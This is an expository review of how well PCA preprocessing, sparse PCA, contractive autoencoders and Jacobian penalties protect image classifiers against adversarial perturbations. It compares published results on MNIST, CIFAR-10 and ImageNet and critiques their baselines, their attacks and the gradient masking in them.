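Cyranka and colleagues tested only random noise because they saw no efficient way to attack their classifier. They describe it as immune to gradient-based attacks, but this is gradient masking, since sorting images into clusters has no usable derivative. An attacker could still replace the clustering with a smooth approximation or search for errors using only the predicted labels.

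## PCA front ends under deliberate attack

An informed attacker can compute the shortest harmful perturbation for a linear classifier exactly, so gradient masking cannot make such a classifier look more robust than it is. In 2017, Bhagoji and colleagues used this attack on a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST, with and without PCA. Their results were encouraging, but a re-test later that year compared them with a stronger baseline.

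### The original result

Bhagoji and colleagues measured an attack's success as the share of correctly classified images that it turned into errors. With an L2 limit of 0.5, the informed attack succeeded on 99.04% of these images when the classifier used raw pixels, and on 19.75% when it used 80 principal components. Clean accuracy fell from 91.52% to 90.64%. Under attack, the PCA system therefore still classified about 73% of all test images correctly, compared with less than 1% for the original classifier. The perturbation size at which half the test set was misclassified rose from 0.16 to 0.95. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the improvement to PCA removing the low-variance directions, on which the classifier would otherwise put large weights.

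An attacker who does not know about the PCA step does far worse. At the same limit of 0.5, perturbations computed against the raw-pixel classifier fooled the 80-component system on only 2% of images, a tenth of the rate for an informed attacker. At a limit of 1.0, they succeeded on 56.7% of images with 331 components, 5.9% with 100 and 3.4% with 80. The projection removes most of each perturbation, so the test mainly measures how poorly the attack was matched to the system.

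The cost in clean accuracy depends on the classifier and on how many components remain.

| Components kept | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None removed (raw pixels) | 91.52% | 97.47% |
| 331 | 91.37% | 97.35% |
| 100 | 90.89% | 97.36% |
| 80 | 90.64% | 97.25% |
| 60 | 90.47% | 97.38% |
| 40 | 89.03% | 96.71% |

The linear classifier loses 0.88 points at 80 components. The paper's summary of results gives this loss as 0.22 points, and its running text gives it as about 1.2%. The neural network loses exactly 0.22 points at 80 components, so the summary's figure probably comes from the wrong column.

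Part of the improvement reflects how fragile the original classifier was. A perturbation of L2 length 0.16, spread evenly over a digit, changes each pixel by less than 0.006. A linear classifier with a stronger penalty on its weights would have been a harder baseline to improve on. The gain was smaller on a second dataset, in which a linear classifier recognises activities such as walking or sitting from 561 smartphone measurements. Keeping 70 components reduced the informed attack's success at a perturbation size of 0.5 from 77.3% to 48.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

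### Neural networks and anti-whitening

Bhagoji and colleagues then attacked a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. No exact formula exists for the best attack on such a network, so they used one-step attacks and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's iterated search for the smallest harmful perturbation. The table gives success rates for informed attacks only.

| Attack | Limit | Raw pixels | 40 components |
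|---|---|---|---|
| One step, L2 | 1.0 | 41.4% | 16.7% |
| One step, L2 | 1.5 | 72.4% | 39.2% |
| One step, L-infinity | 0.05 | 41.6% | 10.1% |
| One step, L-infinity | 0.11 | 91.6% | 48.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% |

PCA helps in every row, but less than it helped the linear classifier. Under the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, PCA raised the perturbation size needed to fool 90% of images from 1.5 to 2.16, a factor of 1.44. With perturbations limited to 1.5, the PCA system classified about 35% of test images correctly, compared with about 10% for the original network.

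Anti-whitening, which multiplies each coordinate by its variance raised to the power $c/2$ instead of deleting the low-variance ones, did slightly better than PCA. With $c=2$, the one-step L2 attack succeeded on 17.1% of images at a limit of 1.0 and on 34.4% at 1.5. Clean accuracy was 97.32%, compared with 96.71% for PCA with 40 components. Setting $c=1$ lowered clean accuracy by 0.02 points, and $c=3$ lowered it by 0.64.

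The comparison between anti-whitening and PCA uses only the one-step attack, which missed many of the errors that the Carlini-Wagner attack found in the unprotected network. The small difference between the two methods could change under a stronger attack. Still, anti-whitening discards no information, so its gain over raw pixels must come from how the scale of the inputs affects training, not from compression.

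PCA gave only a marginal gain on a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. Such a network slides small filters across the image, and Bhagoji and colleagues suspected that PCA reduces the local information these filters rely on.

### The re-test

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the PCA defence with the same kind of fully connected network. They trained 26 versions, using between 9 and 784 components, and attacked each one with full knowledge of the system. Their attack had to make the network predict one particular wrong class, which usually takes a larger perturbation than making it predict any wrong class.

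The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring on average a perturbation nearly three times as large as the version with all 784 did. Versions with more than 25 components classified at least 97% of clean digits correctly, while those with fewer were less accurate. The re-test confirmed that PCA makes this network more robust, and by a larger factor than Bhagoji and colleagues had measured with 40 components.

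Carlini and Wagner then added a baseline missing from the original comparison, an undefended convolutional network. It classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly, and fooling it required a larger average perturbation than fooling even the 25-component network. They concluded that the PCA defence is not secure against informed attacks.

The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they compare PCA with different baselines. PCA is a large improvement over feeding raw pixels to the same network. But a PCA code records how strongly each of a few whole-image patterns is present, so it has no neighbouring pixels for a filter to slide across, and a classifier that takes the code as input gives up convolution. A comparison between two fully connected networks doesn't measure this loss, because neither uses convolution. On MNIST, the loss outweighed the benefit of PCA in both accuracy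 and robustness.

To test whether PCA could help a convolutional network, Carlini and Wagner projected each digit onto the leading components, mapped the result back to a 28 by 28 image, and trained a convolutional network on these rebuilt images. With at least 25 components, the network reached 99% accuracy, but it was no harder to fool than one trained on the original images. This agrees with the marginal gain that Bhagoji and colleagues had found.

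A projection can help only if the classifier would otherwise rely on the deleted directions. A convolutional network applies the same few filter weights across the image, which may already keep it from putting large weights on obscure combinations of pixels. Carlini and Wagner did not test this explanation. Their attack also fooled the unprotected convolutional network, though it needed a larger change to do so.

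Later papers have cited the re-test for opposite conclusions. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020) cites it and the original paper as showing that PCA is an effective defence against certain attacks on small datasets. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) cites a re-test of the PCA defence as showing that it fails against white-box attacks, and adds that using dimensionality reduction to make image classifiers robust is counterintuitive because these classifiers need detailed information. *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks* (Al-Najjar and Megyeri, 2022) again reports a significant benefit. Both readings of the re-test are incomplete, because PCA made one network almost three times as hard to fool but that network was still a poor choice.

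### The blank border of MNIST

Early enthusiasm for PCA came partly from the finding in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients on the low-ranked principal components. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed detecting attacks by the variance of these coefficients after whitening. If attacks depended on these components, deleting them should remove most of the danger.

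Carlini and Wagner reproduced the pattern on MNIST and traced it to how the dataset was made. Each digit sits in the middle of a larger grid, so the pixels around the border are nearly always black. The last principal components consist almost entirely of these border pixels, and the last 74 together hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. An ordinary attack isn't designed to avoid the border pixels, so it brightens some of them slightly. This produces coefficients that no natural digit has, which are easy to detect.

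An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid changing the border. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial digits that changed only the leading components, and the detector missed them. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images even when the attack was not restricted in this way.

The CIFAR-10 result conflicts with that of Hendrycks and Gimpel, who reported reliable detection there too. Two differences in method may explain this. Hendrycks and Gimpel whitened the coefficients, which magnifies small deviations in the weakest components, whereas Carlini and Wagner averaged the plain absolute values. Carlini and Wagner also searched for the nearest adversarial image, while one of the earlier attacks moved pixels by a fixed step of 10/255. That step may have produced larger perturbations than an attacker needs,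 and a detector that catches only those offers little protection.

An attack on MNIST designed without knowledge of the PCA front end is a lenient test, because some of the perturbation falls on border pixels that never vary. Any PCA projection removes that part without reducing accuracy. Photographs have fewer directions that can be discarded this way.

### Adding adversarial training

Bhagoji and colleagues suggested combining PCA with adversarial training. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment with this combination on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with the projection built into the first layer of an adversarially trained network. The paper concludes that dimensionality reduction conflicts with the aims of adversarial training.

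Its stated reason is that PCA minimises the distance between data points and a hyperplane, while adversarial training increases such distances. This is not convincing as it stands, because the distances are to different things. PCA keeps the data close to the subspace it projects onto, while adversarial training pushes the data away from boundaries inside the classifier, so an image can be close to the subspace and far from the boundaries.

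The hyperplanes of normally trained networks lined up more closely with the leading principal components than those of adversarially trained networks did. One would expect the reverse if robustness came mainly from relying on high-variance directions. The choice of norm may explain the result. If the adversarial training used an L-infinity limit, as is common on MNIST, it would favour weights concentrated on a few pixels, whereas principal components spread over many.

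### PCA on colour photographs

In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) computed principal components separately for each image, because finding them for a large collection of photographs takes a great deal of computation. They treated each row of a colour channel as a data point, kept 36 components and rebuilt the image from them. In a second version, they cut the image into patches of 13 by 13 pixels and kept 13 of the 169 components. They compared these methods with JPEG compression and a wavelet method that removes small fluctuations, among other defences.

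Shaham and colleagues used 1,000 photographs and two pretrained networks, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, without retraining them. Accuracy on unattacked images fell because the networks had not been trained on images simplified in this way.

| Preprocessing | Inception-v3, clean | Inception-v4, clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| PCA on rows | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| PCA on patches | 73.0% | 81.1% |
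| JPEG | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Wavelet soft-thresholding | 91.1% | 94.1% |

The weakest attacker tested computed perturbations on Inception-v3 and applied them to Inception-v4. Perturbations below 8% of the image's L2 norm did little harm to the undefended network, so in this range a PCA step that lowers accuracy by 11 to 16 points makes the results worse. PCA did not perform well against larger transferred perturbations either. When the attacker computed perturbations on the target network itself but did not know about the preprocessing, JPEG was mostly the best defence, although PCA on patches and soft-thresholding beat it against large one-step perturbations.

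Shaham and colleagues also tried two informed attacks. The first, a method from Athalye and colleagues, applies the preprocessing step in the forward pass but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The second, which they call a filtered gradient attack, applies the defence's filter to the gradient, so that little of the perturbation falls on components the defence will delete. JPEG held up best against both.

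Neither attack is a strong test, because each takes a single step. The filtered attack also takes the sign of every entry after filtering, which puts back some of the components it removed. Shaham and colleagues tuned each defence against the attacker who did not know about the defence. An iterated attack would probably lower all the accuracies further and could change their order.

*The Dimension Effect on Adversarial Learning Phenomena*, a master's thesis by Leibovitz (2020), used a method closer to that of Bhagoji and colleagues. Leibovitz computed principal components for a whole dataset, rebuilt every image from them and trained a new convolutional network on the results. On INTEL, a set of colour photographs, a one-step attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.07 reduced the original network's accuracy to 25.4%. A network trained on PCA reconstructions that kept 99.9% of the variance scored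 53.9% on the same attacked images.

Leibovitz computed every perturbation against the original network, so the attack did not account for the defence. The improvement was not specific to PCA, since reducing each picture to 20 colours raised accuracy to 60.5% and blurring also helped. Each preprocessing method had its own newly trained network, and perturbations made for one network usually lose some of their effect on another. The comparison does not include a second network trained on unaltered photographs, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from changing the network alone.

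On CIFAR-10, codes that kept only 80% or 85% of the variance did worse than milder reductions against small perturbations, but better than the other methods against perturbations above 0.1. This fits the expected trade-off between detail and stability. But the tests did not include an attacker who knew about the PCA step, so the results do not contradict the finding that PCA gives convolutional networks little or no protection.

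### Recovering the label by removing components

PCA can also help detect attacked images. Jere and colleagues computed components from the rows of a single image, which gives 224 components for an image 224 pixels high. They removed the components one at a time, weakest first, and reclassified the image after each removal until the predicted class changed. Using only the number of components left at that point and the classifier's confidence, a second, small classifier could tell attacked images from clean ones with 94.81% accuracy, or 93.36% when the attack or the network differed from the one used in its training.

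In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) repeated the experiment with more attacks and found the earlier figures highly optimistic. They also added a step that tries to restore the correct label by outputting the first new class that appears as components are removed. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs. The third column shows how well a small neural network distinguished attacked images from clean ones. The fourth shows how often the relabelling rule gave the correct class when applied to every attacked image, and the last shows how often the classifier's second-ranked class was correct.

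| Attack | Setting | Detection accuracy | Relabelling correct | Second choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 99.0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 8.8% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 82.5% | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 77.0% | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| One step | 0.03 | 72.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| One step | 0.1 | 70.5% | 11.1% | 2.8% |

The perfect score against the Carlini-Wagner attack is due more to the attack than to PCA. This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, so it stops just past the boundary, where the true class usually still ranks second. Almost any small disturbance may move the image back across. PGD and the one-step attack use their full allowance and push the image further into the wrong class. Raising the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting also pushes the image further, so an attacker could probably defeat the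 relabelling rule this way. On another network, VGG-11, the rule recovered only 83.4% of labels even against the usual version of the attack.

The rule also causes errors on clean images. It always outputs a class different from the original prediction, so whenever the detector wrongly flags a correctly classified image, the final output is wrong. The success rates don't include these errors because they cover only attacked images. All the attacks were designed without knowledge of the detector, and Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knew about it could bypass it.

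A detector that applies PCA to a network's hidden layers did worst against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the one that row-wise PCA handled best. Li and Li, who designed the detector, reported that its first stage caught 80% of attacks from an older method with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner tested it with their attack, it caught 62% on MNIST and raised false alarms on 37% of natural images, compared with 56% and 40% on CIFAR-10. A detector that does well against one attack can therefore do much worse against another, even when the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection.

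### Sparse components

Steunou and colleagues tested whether sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels, withstands attacks better than ordinary PCA. They kept about 5% of the weights in each sparse component, then fed ordinary and sparse codes of 100 to 200 numbers into the same kind of small neural network. The two systems had nearly equal accuracy on clean images.

Under an informed one-step attack on MNIST with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At a limit of 0.2, sparse PCA kept accuracy around 70%, while ordinary PCA left it close to chance. The advantage of sparse PCA was even clearer under iterated attacks. Results on greyscale images of airplanes and frogs followed a similar pattern at lower accuracy. Using more components raised accuracy on clean images but slightly reduced robustness, and this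 trade-off was milder with sparse PCA.

The differences were smaller in two other tests. With L2 limits of up to 0.20, the two systems performed alike on MNIST at small limits and diverged as the limit grew, while sparse PCA had a clearer lead on airplanes and frogs. Steunou and colleagues also used the Square Attack, which changes random square regions of an image and needs only the classifier's output probabilities. With 5,000 queries per image, sparse PCA had only a slight advantage on airplanes and frogs. This could mean that gradient attacks understate how vulnerable the sparse system is, or that the Square Attack is too weak to separate the two.

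### What the sparse certificate explains

Steunou and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the improvement. The safe radius of a linear classifier with weights $u$ is its margin divided by $\|W^\top u\|_1$ for L-infinity limits and by $\|W^\top u\|_2$ for L2 limits, and they argue that sparsity reduces both norms.

The argument works for a single component and an L-infinity limit. A unit-length component with 5% of its 784 weights nonzero (about 39) has an L1 norm of at most $\sqrt{39} \approx 6.2$, while a dense component's can reach 28. With the same margin, a classifier that used only the sparse component could therefore have a radius up to 4.5 times as large as one that used only a dense component.

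The advantage of sparse components can disappear when a classifier combines many of them, as real classifiers do. Suppose twenty sparse components each cover a separate set of 39 pixels, with equal weights inside each set. A classifier that gives all twenty the same weight then weights 780 pixels equally. If the combined weight vector has unit length, its L1 norm is $\sqrt{780} \approx 28$, as large as for a dense component. Such combinations are easy to form with 100 to 200 components in the code, so how much sparsity helps depends on what the classifier learns.

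The paper tries to cover all classifiers at once with the bound

$$\|W^\top u\|_1 \le \|u\|_2 \sum_j \|w_j\|_2,$$

where $w_j$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to pixel $j$. But each row of $W$ has unit length, so the squared column lengths always add up to the number of components, whether $W$ is sparse or not. With 100 components spread evenly over 784 pixels, the sum of the column lengths is 280 in both cases. Sparsity lowers this sum only if the components concentrate on fewer pixels overall. For ordinary PCA the bound is also very loose, since perpendicular unit rows already guarantee $\|W^\top u\|_1 \le 28\,\|u\|_2$.

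The argument fails for L2 attacks. The largest factor by which $W$ can stretch an L2 perturbation is 1 for ordinary PCA. It is at least 1 for any matrix with unit-length rows, because a unit perturbation along one row changes that row's coordinate by 1. The stated constraints do not require sparse rows to be perpendicular, and the factor exceeds 1 when they are not. For example, two unit rows with an inner product of 0.5 stretch some perturbations by $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$. Sparsity therefore cannot improve the L2 bound through the projection, so the L2 advantage on airplanes and frogs needs another explanation.

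One possible explanation is the scale of the codes. Sparse components usually capture less variance than ordinary ones, so the network after them may receive smaller inputs. It would then need larger weights to draw the same boundaries in pixel space, and 20 passes through the training data may not be enough to reach them. The resulting classifier could be smoother, and therefore more robust, regardless of which pixels each component uses. Anti-whitening had already shown that rescaling alone can change a network's robustness. Steunou and colleagues describe centring the images but not matching the scale of the two codes. One could test this explanation by multiplying the ordinary PCA codes by a constant, so that their average length equals that of the sparse codes, and then retraining the network.

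The certificates do not directly apply to the experiments because the tested networks are nonlinear. Steunou and colleagues recommend reporting the share of images certified at each radius for linear classifiers, but they report only accuracies under attack. They also compare sparse PCA only with ordinary PCA, not with a network on raw pixels or a convolutional network. Sparse PCA may outperform ordinary PCA on MNIST but still do worse than the undefended convolutional network that beat ordinary PCA in 2017.

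## Contractive penalties in trained classifiers

The derivation does not determine how much robustness a contractive penalty adds, because the penalty does not restrict the classifier that follows. Most experiments on this question penalise a whole classifier rather than a separate front end.

### The original measurements

In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, the conference version of their technical report, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) compared several encoders with 1,000 sigmoid units each. They trained each encoder without labels, used its weights as the first layer of a classifier, and then adjusted the whole network with labels (fine-tuning). The table gives the average Jacobian norm before fine-tuning, in units of $10^{-5}$, and the test error after it.

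| Autoencoder | MNIST norm | MNIST error | Grey CIFAR-10 norm | Grey CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 7.3 | 1.14% | 2.4 | 47.9% |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 8.6 | 1.18% | 4.9 | 54.8% |
| Denoising, random pixels set to 0 | 78.7 | 1.57% | 4.9 | 49.0% |
| Weight decay | 50.0 | 1.68% | 34.9 | 55.0% |
| Plain | 175 | 1.78% | 44.9 | 55.5% |

The Jacobian norms are far too small for encoders whose outputs still distinguish digits, so they were probably divided by the number of matrix entries, and only their ratios are informative. On MNIST, the contractive penalty made the norm 24 times smaller than in the plain autoencoder. Denoising with Gaussian noise reduced it nearly as much and led to only four more errors per 10,000 images than the contractive penalty.

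Rifai and colleagues report a strong correlation between the norm of the encoder's Jacobian and the final classification error. On the greyscale photographs, however, the size of a difference in norm doesn't predict the size of the difference in error. The two denoising autoencoders have almost equal norms, but their errors differ by nearly six points. The autoencoder trained with weight decay has a norm seven times that of the Gaussian denoising autoencoder, with almost the same error.

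All these errors were measured on clean images, so the table does not show whether contraction makes decisions more stable. Fine-tuning may also have undone some of the contraction, because its objective did not include the penalty. Saturated units change slowly during training, which would help preserve their flat response, but the classification loss rewards large differences between scores, and nothing limited the weights of the new output layer. Rifai and colleagues did not measure the norm again after fine-tuning.

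Their closest experiment to a noise test used digits on backgrounds of random pixels. One contractive layer gave an error of 13.6% and two gave 10.9%, compared with 10.3% for three denoising layers and 6.7% for three restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of unsupervised network. On the same number of ordinary digits, two contractive layers gave an error of 2.5%, the lowest of all the methods.

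### Attacking an autoencoder and a classifier together

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, began with an autoencoder that compresses an image of a digit to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. They trained it to turn attacked digits back into the originals and to leave clean digits unchanged. When they placed it in front of an existing classifier, error on perturbations computed against a classifier without the autoencoder fell from nearly 100% to between 2% and 9%.

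They then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network. The table gives the average distortion needed to make the network misclassify about 99% or more of the images. If distortion means the root mean square change per pixel, as the size of the numbers suggests, 0.084 corresponds to an L2 norm of 2.4.

| Classifier | Alone | Behind the autoencoder | Alone, with layer penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
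| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder network, 400 units | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

Putting an autoencoder that compressed the image to 128 numbers in front of the classifier made the system easier to fool, with an informed attacker needing only 40% to 59% of the original distortion. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has more blind spots with respect to classification because it was not trained to classify. They report the same weakness for an autoencoder trained on ordinary Gaussian noise.

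"Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples" (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) drops the separate autoencoder and trains the classifier itself with a contractive penalty on every layer. This raised the distortion needed to fool the classifier by 8% to 27%. Error on clean inputs rose from 1.8% to 2.3% in the smallest network and from 0.9% to 1.2% in the convolutional one, and stayed at 2.0% in the autoencoder network.

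The contractive penalty was only slightly better than simpler methods. For the network with 200 units per layer, the distortion rose to 0.102 with the penalty and 0.099 with Gaussian noise added to every layer during training, with a clean error of 2.0% in both cases. The attack was also fairly crude, using one setting for all images instead of searching for the smallest perturbation of each, so the true distortions may be smaller.

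### Layer penalties and whole-network penalties

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with $n$ layers is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so

$$\|J\|_F=\|J_n\cdots J_1\|_F\le\|J_n\|_F\cdots\|J_1\|_F.$$

The product of the layers' norms bounds the whole network's norm, so keeping every layer's norm small keeps the network's norm small, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. Together they multiply both coordinates by 0.3, which gives a norm of 0.42, while the product of the separate norms is 9. A layer-wise penalty penalizes both stretches heavily even though the other layer offsets each one, so training may lose useful internal features without making the output any steadier.

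Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that their penalty limits what the network can learn. They chose it because the full Jacobian was too expensive to compute. The obvious method needs one backward pass through the network for each of the $C$ classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, instead draw a random vector $v$ of unit length with $C$ entries and use

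$$\|J\|_F^2=C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2.$$

Computing each $v^\top J$ takes one backward pass. Drawing one $v$ per image gives a noisy estimate of the penalty, but the errors largely cancel over a batch of 100 images. Training took about 1.3 times as long as it did without the penalty on MNIST, and at most about twice as long in the other experiments.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, found that penalising the Jacobian of one of the two layers before the output, with respect to the pixels, generally gave less robustness than penalising the Jacobian of the output itself. A contractive autoencoder used as a front end has the same limitation, because its penalty covers only the map from the input to the code.

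### Penalising the classifier's own Jacobian

Jakubovitz and Giryes first train a network normally and then continue with the penalty added, so no later training can undo the contraction. Their justification is a first-order bound. If $m$ is the smallest gap between the correct class's score and another score, the L2 distance to an error is at least about

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}.$$

They measured this distance with DeepFool, an informed attack that repeatedly treats the nearest class boundary as flat and moves towards it. The table gives the distance as a percentage of the image's L2 length.

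| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Both | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

On MNIST, the penalty cut the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.03, a factor of 4.4, but the distance grew by a factor of only 1.7. Based on the bound, this may be because scaling down all the scores shrinks both the norm and the margin without moving the decision boundary. The Jacobian also grows as an image is moved towards an error. In the penalised network, its norm was 1.7 times as large at the attacked images as at the originals.

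Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with a penalty on the norm of its Jacobian. The penalty reduced the norm from 32.9 to 1.1, and clean accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 98.9% without it. Weight decay alone reduced the norm to 4.6, with 99.2% accuracy. The penalised network was more robust to both random noise and iterated white-box attacks, and it outperformed an adversarially trained network. However, the adversarially trained network was trained only on one-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the iterated attack could change each pixel by up to 0.125.

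The penalty helped less with a natural change in the images. When Hoffman and colleagues tested the same networks on digits from a different collection, the penalty raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, while weight decay raised it to 83.3%.

Harder tests on photographs were much less favourable. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Their gradient penalty acts on the gradient of the loss rather than the full Jacobian of the scores. They also propose JARN, which trains the loss gradient to look like the input image instead of making it small.

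| Training | Clean | One step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Uniform pixel noise | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 7.5% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 45.9% |

The gradient penalty doubled accuracy under the one-step attack but gave no protection against 20 steps, and even training on random noise did better. Clean accuracy rose slightly with the penalty, so a heavier penalty might have added some robustness. JARN's accuracy fell steeply between 5 and 20 steps, and a longer attack would probably lower it further. Adversarial training lost much less accuracy when the attack took more steps, but it reduced clean accuracy by almost eight points.

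The choice of norm may explain part of the difference between these results and those of Jakubovitz and Giryes. A squared L2 penalty on the gradient suits L2 attacks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) explains that the matching penalty for L-infinity attacks uses the gradient's L1 norm. It also describes the earlier experimental evidence on gradient penalties as mixed.

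### Small derivatives and distant errors

The usual argument for gradient penalties is that small gradients make gradient-based attacks harder. The main objection is that, for the same reason, the apparent robustness may be gradient masking.

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) judged that contractive penalties required too much computation for wide layers and reduced accuracy too much. They instead adapted a less computationally demanding penalty from saturating autoencoders, which pushes units into the flat parts of their activation functions. Under a one-step attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.25, an ordinary sigmoid network classified no MNIST digits correctly, while the saturated network classified 94.4% correctly.

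Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a network similar to Nayebi and Ganguli's. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the computed gradient was exactly zero, so the attack had not changed the image. They then computed the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids and used the resulting perturbations to attack the original network. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. Without the original code, they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks.

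Contractive encoders with sigmoid units may share this problem to some degree, since 86% of the units in the MNIST encoder were saturated. But Rifai and colleagues count a unit as saturated when its output is below 0.05 or above 0.95, and the sigmoid's slope at those thresholds is still about a fifth of its maximum, so the gradient need not vanish. An informed test of such an encoder should still include an attack that uses gentler sigmoids.

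Hoffman and colleagues' results with random noise are the best evidence against the objection that the penalty only masks gradients. Noise does not use gradients, so if a penalised network withstands it better, at least some boundaries must have moved away from the images. The noise results do not show how much of the measured gain against attacks is real rather than an effect of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking should be treated as a matter of degree and proposes several metrics for it.

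The penalty's effect also depends on which outputs it covers. A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output barely changes when one class scores far above the rest. Training can therefore reduce a penalty on the probabilities' derivatives by making the classifier more confident rather than more stable. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) penalises the derivatives of the raw scores instead, which makes this problem less of a concern.

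The other objection is that a penalised network loses capacity and can no longer represent some useful distinctions. Hoffman and colleagues agree for layer-wise penalties, citing reports that these lower clean accuracy while improving robustness only marginally. They found no such loss with the whole-network penalty on MNIST, but a network trained on MNIST has plenty of spare capacity.

### Newer penalties

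Layer-wise penalties have returned despite these criticisms. *DREG* (2026) applies the contractive autoencoder's penalty to every layer and averages the results. The paper presents the penalty's sensitivity to local slopes as an advantage over penalties on the full Jacobian, but the bound on the whole network is as loose as in Gu and Rigazio's version.

Other recent work keeps the whole Jacobian but measures it with a different norm. The Frobenius norm adds up the sensitivities of all the scores, so with 100 classes it can be large even if no single score is very sensitive. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) instead penalises the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the sensitivity of the most sensitive score. The paper reports gains in clean accuracy and adversarial robustness on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, photograph datasets with 100 and 200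 classes. When the penalty was computed only once every few training steps, it still beat the other norms and added almost no training time.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) estimates the Frobenius norm with random vectors, much as Hoffman and colleagues do. It draws the vectors from the output space rather than the input space, which avoids an extra forward pass through the classifier.

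*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) applies the idea to networks that transform an image continuously, following a differential equation, rather than layer by layer. Its penalties encourage the paths of neighbouring images to converge throughout the transformation. The paper reports good results on noisy and adversarially attacked images.

### Raising the penalty weight

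For a linear classifier, the Jacobian penalty is ordinary weight decay, and the effect of increasing it can be calculated. In the earlier example with two directions, the low-variance direction separates the classes well but is fragile. Fitting the classifier by least squares to labels of $+1$ and $-1$, with $\alpha$ times the squared length of its weight vector added to the loss, gives weights proportional to $2/(1+\alpha)$ and $0.2/(0.01+\alpha)$. The attack has an L2 limit of 0.4, as before.

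| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Clean | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 80.2% |
| 0.09 | 98.6% | 94.7% |
| 0.3 | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| Very large | 97.8% | 94.7% |

A small penalty barely lowers accuracy, because it mainly reduces the weight on the fragile direction. Raising the penalty above about 0.3 slightly lowers both accuracies. The accuracy of this linear classifier never collapses, because even very small weights keep a useful direction. A neural network can do worse, since under a heavy penalty, misclassifying a few awkward images may increase the total loss less than bending the boundary around them.

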